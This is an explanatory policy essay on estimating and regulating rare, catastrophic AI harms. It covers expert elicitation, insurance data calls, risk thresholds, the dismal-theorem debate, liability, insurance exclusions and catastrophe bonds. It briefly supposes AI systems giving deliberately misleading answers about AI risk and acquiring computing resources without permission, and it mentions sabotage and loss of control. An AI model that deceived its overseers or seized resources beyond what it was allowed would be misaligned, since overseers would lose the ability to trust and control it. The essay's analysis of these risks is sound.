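Adding more scenarios would help with the last problem, but nobody knows how many would be enough. Participants in a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts suggested that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can't show that a risk is acceptably small, but it can still show which safeguard would help most, since two models might give different totals for the damage but rank the safeguards in the same order.

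Some parts of these models can be tested. If a model predicts that AI will multiply phishing losses by ten and they stay flat for several years, something in the model is wrong. But an accurate phishing forecast would be little evidence that the model is right about an attack on the power grid, which involves different steps and has almost no precedent.

### Asking experts

Both methods above depend on expert judgment, so it matters how researchers collect it. Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's reasoning and then answer again. They invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range, then revised their answers after a workshop discussion. A single attack scenario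 required about 50 sets of estimates from each person.

Experts can be badly overconfident, so some studies score them before using their estimates. The best-known method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, mixes the real questions with others whose answers only the organisers know. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the right answer. An expert with only 11 correct ranges gets little or no weight in the final estimate, while one whose ranges are reliable and narrow gets more.

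This scoring is hard to apply to catastrophes, because questions with known answers are usually about ordinary events. Someone who estimates last year's ransomware payments well may have no special insight into an attack that has never happened. Murray and colleagues had no known answers to score against, so they checked whether experts who were far from the group average also gave wider ranges. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, averaging 0.38. This measures whether experts recognise that they are outliers, but an outlier may be right.

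How researchers combine experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose five experts put the annual chance of a disaster at 10%, 1%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The median is 1%, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.4%. The ordinary average is 2.4%, mostly because of the 10% estimate. Similarly, if one expert's estimate of harm had an infinite mean, the pooled mean would also be infinite, just as one business line with an infinite mean loss makes the whole bank's mean loss infinite.

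Disagreement about the worst outcomes from AI is much wider than in this example. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even assuming pragmatic safety measures, the experts put the chance above 5% for every type of risk.

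Forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Part of the gap comes from definitions, as one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. The Delphi definition also sets unequal thresholds for deaths and financial losses. At $10 million per death, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold of $100 billion. Cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so an expert who added up AI's contribution over five years could reach the financial threshold without imagining a mass-casualty event.

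The answers are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the other catastrophes happened only alongside the likeliest one, it could be as low as about 22%, the figure for that one. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance and note that the risks are probably correlated.

Waiting until 2030 won't do much to show which forecast is more accurate, because the absence of a catastrophe is only 1.11 times as likely under a 0.1% forecast as under a 10% forecast (0.999 divided by 0.9). A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but the purpose of the estimates is to help avoid one.

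It may be possible to find out why the experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew more, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about AI safety, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

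Some researchers now use language models as experts because they are cheap and can answer thousands of questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports that estimates from a panel of models were accurate and well calibrated on three benchmarks and when compared with three earlier expert studies. The evidence is less encouraging for rare, very large losses. Murray and colleagues compared models with human experts in only one scenario. The models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates of the total loss became more heavy-tailed as the assumed AI became more capable, but the models' estimates did not.

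Agreement between language models is weak evidence that they are right. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, and newer models agreed more closely than older ones. The models learned from much of the same text, so hundreds of them may amount to only a few independent opinions. Jackson and colleagues add that asking AI systems to estimate the risks of AI is somewhat circular, especially if future systems have reasons to give misleading answers.

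### Pricing a fixed scenario

An insurer can estimate what a disaster would cost without knowing how likely it is. American terrorism insurance relies on such estimates every year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and has the government pay most of the very largest losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the Act's annual "data call" and proposes a version for AI.

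The Treasury writes a detailed scenario. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. It includes the coordinates of the crash and assumes that cloud service returns within 168 hours. Each insurer estimates the claims it would face and how much it and the government would each pay. A contractor combines the estimates and passes them to the Treasury without the insurers' names. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond.

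The main benefit is that the government can see how losses accumulate across insurers, which individual companies' records tend to hide. If 200 insurers each found that they would owe $300 million after the same cloud failure, each might consider the loss manageable, but the total would be $60 billion. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, the total exceeded $240 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risks. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory behind the proposal and argues that analysts have trouble even listing the disasters they should assign probabilities to. People tend to assume that the worst event they have seen is about as bad as things can get. Writing new scenarios every year is meant to counter this assumption, and it can reveal useful precautions even if the cost estimates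 are rough.

A common objection is that an AI disaster could be much larger and stranger than a terrorist attack and set off other disasters. Carpenter and colleagues accept this but argue that the consequences may still be familiar. For example, insurers can estimate the cost of a long power cut whether or not AI caused it. They add that many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in autumn 2001, and that the existing terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

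The recovery of terrorism insurance is weaker evidence than it seems. The government promised in 2002 to share losses, but the first data call was in 2016, so the promise probably explains much of the recovery. Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriters to play down the least plausible catastrophes, which would calm exaggerated fears about AI. But in the data call, the Treasury chooses the event and insurers only estimate its cost. Insurers could correct an inflated damage figure, but an implausible scenario would still produce a large loss estimate.

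The method could also miss a large share of the harm from AI. The data call counts insured losses, and insurers may exclude AI failures from their policies. If they all did, a scenario in which a faulty model ruined thousands of small businesses could produce an estimate close to zero. Anthropic also warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity to pay, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An AI version of the data call would have to ask for total losses, including those of people with no insurance, and insurers know much less about total losses than about insured ones.

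Bank stress tests are similar, but their results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. Each year the US Federal Reserve imagines a severe recession and estimates how much large banks would lose in it. In the 2024 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, and the Federal Reserve estimated losses of about $685 billion across 31 banks. It has a big advantage over anyone who tests AI companies, because past recessions provide data on how many borrowers stop paying.

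Even so, a stress test covers only the crises that someone thought of. The main scenario for 2023 had interest rates falling, as they usually do in a recession. Silicon Valley Bank failed that March largely because rates had risen and its bonds had lost value. The bank was not yet part of the test, but the scenario would not have exposed its main weakness anyway. A yearly AI exercise would need several different scenarios, and perhaps outsiders to write some of them.

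### Should there be a numerical limit?

If regulators had reliable estimates, they could set a limit on acceptable risk, as they do in other industries. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain, the risk a nuclear plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

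*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for limits of this kind. AI companies currently mostly use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. These are easier to check but, unlike a numerical limit, they don't state how much harm the company is willing to risk. A numerical limit also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an inconvenient result, that the risk was acceptable all along.

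Koessler and colleagues acknowledge several objections to risk limits. Estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, a firm limit would reward companies for producing low estimates, and somebody has to decide how to weigh harm against the benefits of a general-purpose technology. They conclude that risk limits should help set capability thresholds but should not be the sole basis for deciding whether to release a model. They would give the limits more weight if the estimates improved.

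*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar compromise from a meeting of experts in Oxford. It recommends that risk managers use numbers where they can, starting with cybersecurity, because attacks are common and there is a system for reporting them. For some other risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, it describes estimates as having "unacceptably large error bars". For these it recommends a set of representative scenarios, with a system moving into a higher tier as more of a harmful scenario comes true. Where even that is impossible, it recommends capability thresholds.

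Whether error bars are too large depends on the limit. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a billion-dollar disaster. If the estimate for a system ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the regulator can't tell whether it passes. A range of 1% to 10% is also vague, but the system clearly fails. Caputo and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which in the first case would mean judging the system by the upper end of the range. That protects the public better, but it gives companies a reason to report ranges that are too narrow, so somebody independent has to check them.

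Aviation's limit also works because engineers can test components separately. If three backup systems each fail once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. Shared faults would undo much of that benefit, as they do with backup AI models, but engineers can look for them in a hydraulic system. Showing that three AI safeguards don't share a weakness is much harder, particularly if they use similar models.

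Risk methods and regulation have moved somewhat towards numerical estimates since 2024. The SaferAI method is meant to support statements such as "we are 90% confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion", which a regulator could compare with a limit. California's SB 53 gives numbers for catastrophic harm but not for its acceptable probability, so it doesn't set a risk threshold in Koessler and colleagues' sense. The EU's code of practice asks providers of the most powerful models to estimate systemic risks with state-of-the-art methods, but Jackson and colleagues say there is still no consensus on what those methods are.

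Their workshop also gives a reason to use different estimates for different purposes. A rough central estimate may be enough to decide which safeguard to fund first. But a company would need a defensible upper bound to show that a model is safe to release, and neither the cyberattack models nor the scenario exercises provide one. A numerical limit could still be useful now for rejecting systems whose risk is clearly too high, though it would be much less trustworthy as proof that a system is safe.

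### What an estimate should report

An estimate should include a range, the assumption that affects it most and the evidence that would change it. For the warehouse robots, the company could report that a failure will cost between $1,500 and $51,000 on average, depending on whether one failure in 10,000 or one in 100 is extreme. It should add that it has never seen an extreme failure and that the $5 million cost of one is also a guess. If the next 3,000 failures included no extreme one, the upper figure would fall to about $6,000. One extreme failure in the next 100 would make the lower figure very hard to defend.

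A single number calculated from the same inputs, such as "$6,000 per failure", would look more precise but be much less useful, because a reader could not tell that 83% of it came from events nobody had observed.

The report should also say whose losses it covers. The warehouse's own costs don't include an injured worker's lost income or a customer's missed delivery. The report should state that a scenario's range assumes the event has happened, because readers can easily mistake a $60 billion scenario for a forecast. Expert surveys should show the spread of individual answers as well as the average, since an average of 2.4% could mean that everyone is mildly worried or that one person in five is very worried.

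## How could rules take account of rare, very large harms?

Estimates of AI's worst harms have wide ranges and rest on untested assumptions, but legislators still have to decide how much weight to give them. Economists have similarly disagreed over whether a small chance of climate disaster should outweigh everything else in their calculations.

### When the tail decides the answer

Governments often judge a rule by cost-benefit analysis. They multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and compare the harm the rule would prevent with its cost. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this method can break down when nobody knows how bad a disaster could get.

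In Weitzman's model, analysts have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, uncertainty about its width gives the forecast a power-law tail, which more data make thinner but never remove. Losses also hurt more as people get poorer, and the harm from a disaster grows faster with its size than its probability falls. Society should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to have slightly more in that bad future, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

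To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed a floor below which consumption can't fall and based it on how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If a life is worth 100 times a person's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's level. If it is worth 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. But nobody knows what multiple to use for the collapse of civilisation, so the finite answer depends on a guess.

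Weitzman made an exception for risks that can affect only a small part of society's wealth. Most uses of AI probably qualify. A faulty CV-screening tool can do a lot of damage, but it can't ruin the whole economy. This is less certain for a general-purpose model that could help someone attack power grids or make a weapon.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who built some of the first economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that the basic ideas mattered more than the particular mathematics. Nordhaus had objected that Weitzman's way of measuring welfare gives extreme results, but Nordhaus's own climate models measured it the same way. To Weitzman, this showed how fragile the standard results were.

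*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives a practical test of how much the tail matters. Suppose officials are deciding how far from a fault line buildings must be. They plan first for a once-a-century earthquake, then for rarer and rarer ones. If the safe distance hardly changes, the tail is irrelevant. If it changes but levels off, Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, tail dominance is strong and no best policy exists.

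The same test works for AI losses. The table shows the average loss per event when an analyst ignores events rarer than the cutoff, assuming that losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $10,000.

| Tail index α | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | No cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $14,300 | $14,900 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 1.2 | $32,000 | $41,000 | $47,000 | $54,000 | $60,000 |
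| 0.8 | $86,000 | $185,000 | $360,000 | $1.2 million | Infinite |

At α = 1.2 the average settles, though only slowly. At α = 0.8 it never does.

Nordhaus also showed that a heavy tail is not enough to produce an infinite loss of welfare. Suppose the chance that consumption falls to less than 1/x of today's level shrinks as x^(−α), and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. The expected loss is finite if:

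α > η − 1

Economists often set η at 2, in which case the loss is finite only if the tail index α is above 1. With η at 3.5, the loss would be infinite even at an α of 2. Nordhaus considers such results unrealistic because they imply that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance that it would hit. He looked at past collapses in consumption and found no sign so far of a tail heavy enough for the theorem to apply. But the most worrying AI events have no precedent, so economic history is weaker evidence about them.

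The tail still matters when losses have an upper limit, because the average loss depends on where that limit is. With a tail exponent of α = 0.8, raising the limit a thousandfold roughly quadruples the average loss, so the same rule could fail a cost-benefit test under the lower limit and pass easily under the higher one.

Nordhaus's most useful point for regulators may be that the dismal theorem contains no policies. A rule deserves credit only for the harm it would prevent. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect the choice of policy. Similarly, a test that halves a chatbot's everyday errors but would never detect sabotage is no more valuable because sabotage is possible, however terrible it would be. Regulators should therefore give extreme harms the most weight when judging rules that could reduce them, and judge other rules by the ordinary harm they prevent.

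Lawyers disagree along similar lines. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an overwhelming case against regulating AI for existential risks now because regulation would slow down a very beneficial technology. It also cites Cass Sunstein, who accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability, but wants regulators to choose the cheapest way to achieve it.

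### Everyday harm to people with little power

A focus on disasters could draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that risk tiers reflect the views of those with the power to define them. It says regulators can dismiss serious harms as "minimal" risk, and it calls for the people most affected to take part in the discussion. Its concerns include systems that work worse for some groups than others.

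*Whose Safety?* (2026) found that none of the 2,182 AI safety papers in its set named Black communities. The share that mentioned harm to people stayed near 11% while the field grew more than thirtyfold. Attention to catastrophic risk probably didn't cause this gap, because only 28 of the papers (1.3%) were about such risk. Most of the papers in the set described what a model does, such as producing a forbidden answer, without saying who would suffer.

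There is also little evidence that talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown.

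Suppose a regulator can spend €10 million either on preventing €50 million of wrongful benefit refusals or on cutting the annual chance of a €1 trillion disaster by a tenth. The second option prevents €10 million of expected harm a year if that chance is 1 in 10,000, and €100 million if it is 1 in 1,000. Which option is better depends on a probability that nobody can check, while the people who lose their benefits are easy to find. This is a good reason to protect some of the budget for frequent harms and to make developers pay for their own catastrophe testing.

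Concerns about very large harms and everyday harms also overlap. Australia's Robodebt scheme was one of the largest losses on record if it counts as a single event, and it consisted of everyday harms to poor people.

### Six designs

Regulators could account for rare, very large harms in at least six ways. The table shows what information each would require and which harms it could miss.

| Design | What regulators need to know | What it can miss | Closest precedent |
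|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based tiers, revised yearly with severity-weighted incidents | How much harm each use causes | Uses that haven't had a disaster yet | EU AI Act, without the weighting |
| Duties above a level of capability or computing power | Test results, or operations used in training | Simple systems that repeat an error | EU model rules, California, New York |
| Duties above a number of users or a company size | How many people and firms rely on a system | Dangerous tools with few users | EU rules for large online platforms |
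| A charge scaled to exposure and past losses | Amount of use, and the cost of past failures | Improvements in safety that losses don't yet show | Bank capital rules |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Who caused the harm, and how much cover to require | Harm that nobody can trace or that exceeds the cover | American nuclear law |
| Limits on dependence on one supplier | Which firms rely on which models, even indirectly | Errors that different models share | Limits on bank lending to one borrower |

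**Use-based tiers.** Weighting incidents by severity instead of counting them could make the list of high-risk uses unstable. Suppose ten uses are equally dangerous, each causes 20 incidents a year, and α is 1.2. In a typical year, the use with the most harm would show more than twice as much as the middle one, purely by chance, and would have only a one in ten chance of ranking first again the next year. A regulator who revised the list every year would mostly be reacting to the latest disaster. Averaging over ten years, as the bank formula does, would help, but AI products change too quickly for ten-year-old incidents to be very informative. Estimates of how much harm a use could do are less precise, but they would cover disasters that haven't happened.

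*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that training costs and computing power can be poor guides to risk, but argues that they may still be the only workable ones until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. It also argues that a threshold for deciding whether a company may release a model needs careful cost-benefit analysis, because a mistake could block a useful product, while a misplaced threshold does little damage if it only requires a company to register its model. This seems right, and it suggests using crude thresholds to collect information and better evidence to impose restrictions.

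The number of users is the most direct measure of how much harm could accumulate. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever people do on them. A similar rule for AI would cover an ordinary bookkeeping model used by half of all small firms but miss a specialised biology tool with 50 users, one of whom wants to make a pathogen. Company size is easier to check than the number of users, but a small firm can release a model that millions of people download.

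Regulators could require AI suppliers to hold reserves, much as banks must hold capital based on the size of their business and their past losses. Past losses would be a poor guide for AI, because most suppliers that could cause a disaster will have had none in a ten-year record, and they would hold smaller reserves only because they had been lucky. Basing reserves only on use would avoid this problem, but it would reward suppliers for being smaller without rewarding them for being safer. The calculation must also count customers' losses, because an AI supplier can limit by contract what it owes its customers, so its own losses may be tiny when theirs are enormous.

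Rules could limit how much organisations depend on a single AI model. Banks already face a similar limit under international rules, which normally cap a bank's exposure to a single borrower at a quarter of its core capital. A rule for AI could require hospitals or payment companies to show that they can keep working if their main model fails. Limiting a supplier's market share would go further, but it would force some customers to use a worse model, which has its own risks. Regulators would also need to know which model each piece of software uses, and many customers don't know this themselves.

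### Liability on the nuclear model

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The American nuclear industry has a version of this. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required reactor operators to carry insurance, which now provides about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The total comes to about $16 billion. Operators' liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses.

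LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. It also recommends easing the rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars. The usual argument for strict liability is that victims can rarely prove negligence when nobody can explain what an AI system did. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues that this reasoning is biased towards strict liability, according to an abstract on LexBlog.

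The nuclear pool is large partly because its cost is spread across more than 90 American reactors. If five AI developers had to fund a $16 billion pool, each would owe about $3.2 billion, roughly twice what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. But a pool would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, since it would help pay for their accidents.

### When do insurers reduce harm?

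Insurance can make companies less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it by inspecting customers, charging risky ones more or refusing to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, and that this is most likely where the company's incentives were poor to begin with.

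Companies have too little incentive to prevent very large harms partly because they can't lose more than they have. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1% chance a year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $200 million, so it would not spend $500 million a year on a precaution that removed the risk. If it had to buy insurance for the full $100 billion, the premium would be at least $1 billion a year, and the precaution would pay for itself, provided the insurer could verify it. A compulsory policy covering only $500 million would change very little, because the developer could already afford a loss of that size.

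Trout therefore prefers a narrow insurance requirement to a broad one. It would apply only to a few major developers and to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would provide the cover, and a developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. The case is strongest for accidents that hurt bystanders, because customers already punish companies whose products hurt them.

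Trout's employer sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the research. The proposal depends on the insurer judging AI safety well, and critics cite insurers that judged other risks poorly. Some underpriced risks to win customers, and others encouraged box-ticking.

### Insurers are limiting their cover

Insurers are cautious about AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Specialist AI policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover.

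According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of the insurance industry's nine standard tests of insurability because insurers can't put a limit on the largest possible loss, don't know how often losses will happen, and can't see how their customers use AI. CSIS recommends a federal incident database modelled on aviation's, independent organisations to check AI systems, and a government backstop, like the one for nuclear accidents, for disasters that private insurers can't absorb.

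Insurers that have approval to exclude AI losses don't necessarily exclude them. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND read insurers' filings for a report published in September 2026. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) says they found some insurers that exclude AI losses, some that cover them, and a much larger group whose policies don't mention AI. Policies that don't mention AI might still pay out for AI losses, but a dispute is more likely. RAND also has no data on how many insurers have adopted the industry's standard exclusions. CSIS's description of insurers generally retreating from AI coverage may therefore fit the next round of policies better than the current one.

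Claims over intellectual property and training data made up 60% of the lawsuits RAND examined, and misinformation and deepfakes made up 84% of the incidents. These cases reveal little about what happens when a company's own AI system fails, which may also help explain why insurers find AI hard to price. RAND also describes how claims could accumulate without a technical fault. If a court ruled that a common practice was illegal, thousands of companies would face claims at once.

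John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Marsh has an interest in insurers continuing to offer it.

Some developers doubt that insurance could cover the worst cases. Anthropic warns in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company thinks insurers may also lack the expertise. Sellers reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses without a limit) and a copyright settlement that insurance did not fully pay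 for.

Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the insurance market, because a developer that has tried to buy cover should know roughly how much it can get.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers won't. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds like those that cover hurricanes. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and an AI developer would pay them a high return each year. If a defined disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. Developers with better scores on an independent safety index would pay less.

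The proposal assumes an expected annual loss of 2% of the fund and annual payments of 10% to 14% of the fund. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. That is less than a tenth of the CrowdStrike outage's estimated cost to the largest American companies. The goal is a fund of $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

The safety incentive would also be weak at first. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so $10 million a year is about 0.03% of its annualized revenue. A discount on that payment would hardly affect when a company releases a model.

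Deciding what should trigger a payout is also difficult. Court judgments are accurate but can take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring computing resources without permission, allows a fast payout, but someone has to know in advance which events indicate a catastrophe. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments about who was responsible, but it makes careful developers share the cost of harm caused by careless ones. Investors may also dislike the bonds because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares too. AI Frontiers suggests that they could bet against those shares, and adds that a failure to sell the bonds would be a useful warning.

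### One flaw under each design

Suppose 20,000 companies use one supplier's general model to pay their invoices. An update makes the model pay some invoices twice, which costs each company an average of $1,000 a day. Nobody notices for 50 days. The total loss is:

20,000 companies × $1,000 a day × 50 days = $1 billion

Use-based tiers would probably do nothing about harm from an AI system that pays invoices. Paying invoices isn't on the EU's high-risk list, and the Commission couldn't add it afterwards because accounting is outside the eight areas the list covers. A computing threshold would probably cover the supplier, but the required tests are for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and could easily miss a double payment.

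A rule based on reach could require any supplier with more than 10,000 business customers to release each update to 5% of them first. If the trial lasted 60 days, 1,000 companies would lose a total of $50 million before somebody found the flaw. The flaw would go unnoticed in a two-week trial and then affect every customer for another 36 days, bringing the total loss to $734 million. But long trials also delay improvements, including security fixes, so the rule would need a faster route for those fixes.

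A charge would give the supplier a reason to be careful only if regulators counted its customers' losses. Strict liability would let customers claim without proving negligence. If the supplier had $500 million of compulsory cover, its insurer would pay half of the $1 billion in losses and the supplier would owe the rest. The insurer would have a strong reason to ask beforehand how the supplier tests its updates. But customers who expect compensation may check their accounts less often.

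If no supplier could serve more than a quarter of the companies, the loss would be $250 million, although the average loss over many years would be about the same. A second model that checked each payment might help more than a backup, as long as it didn't share the flaw.

The designs work better together. With both the 60-day trial and the cap on market share, the flaw would reach only 250 companies and cost $12.5 million, which specialist policies already on sale could cover. Rules that reduce accumulation can therefore make the remaining risk insurable, and the insurer can check that the supplier follows them.

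The combination is less reliable against sabotage. An attacker who planted the flaw could keep it inactive until the trial had ended. The loss would then be $250 million again, or more if the attacker chose something worse than double payments. Duties to protect the model from tampering, which the EU already imposes on models above its computing threshold, would then matter more than anything the insurer could learn from past claims.
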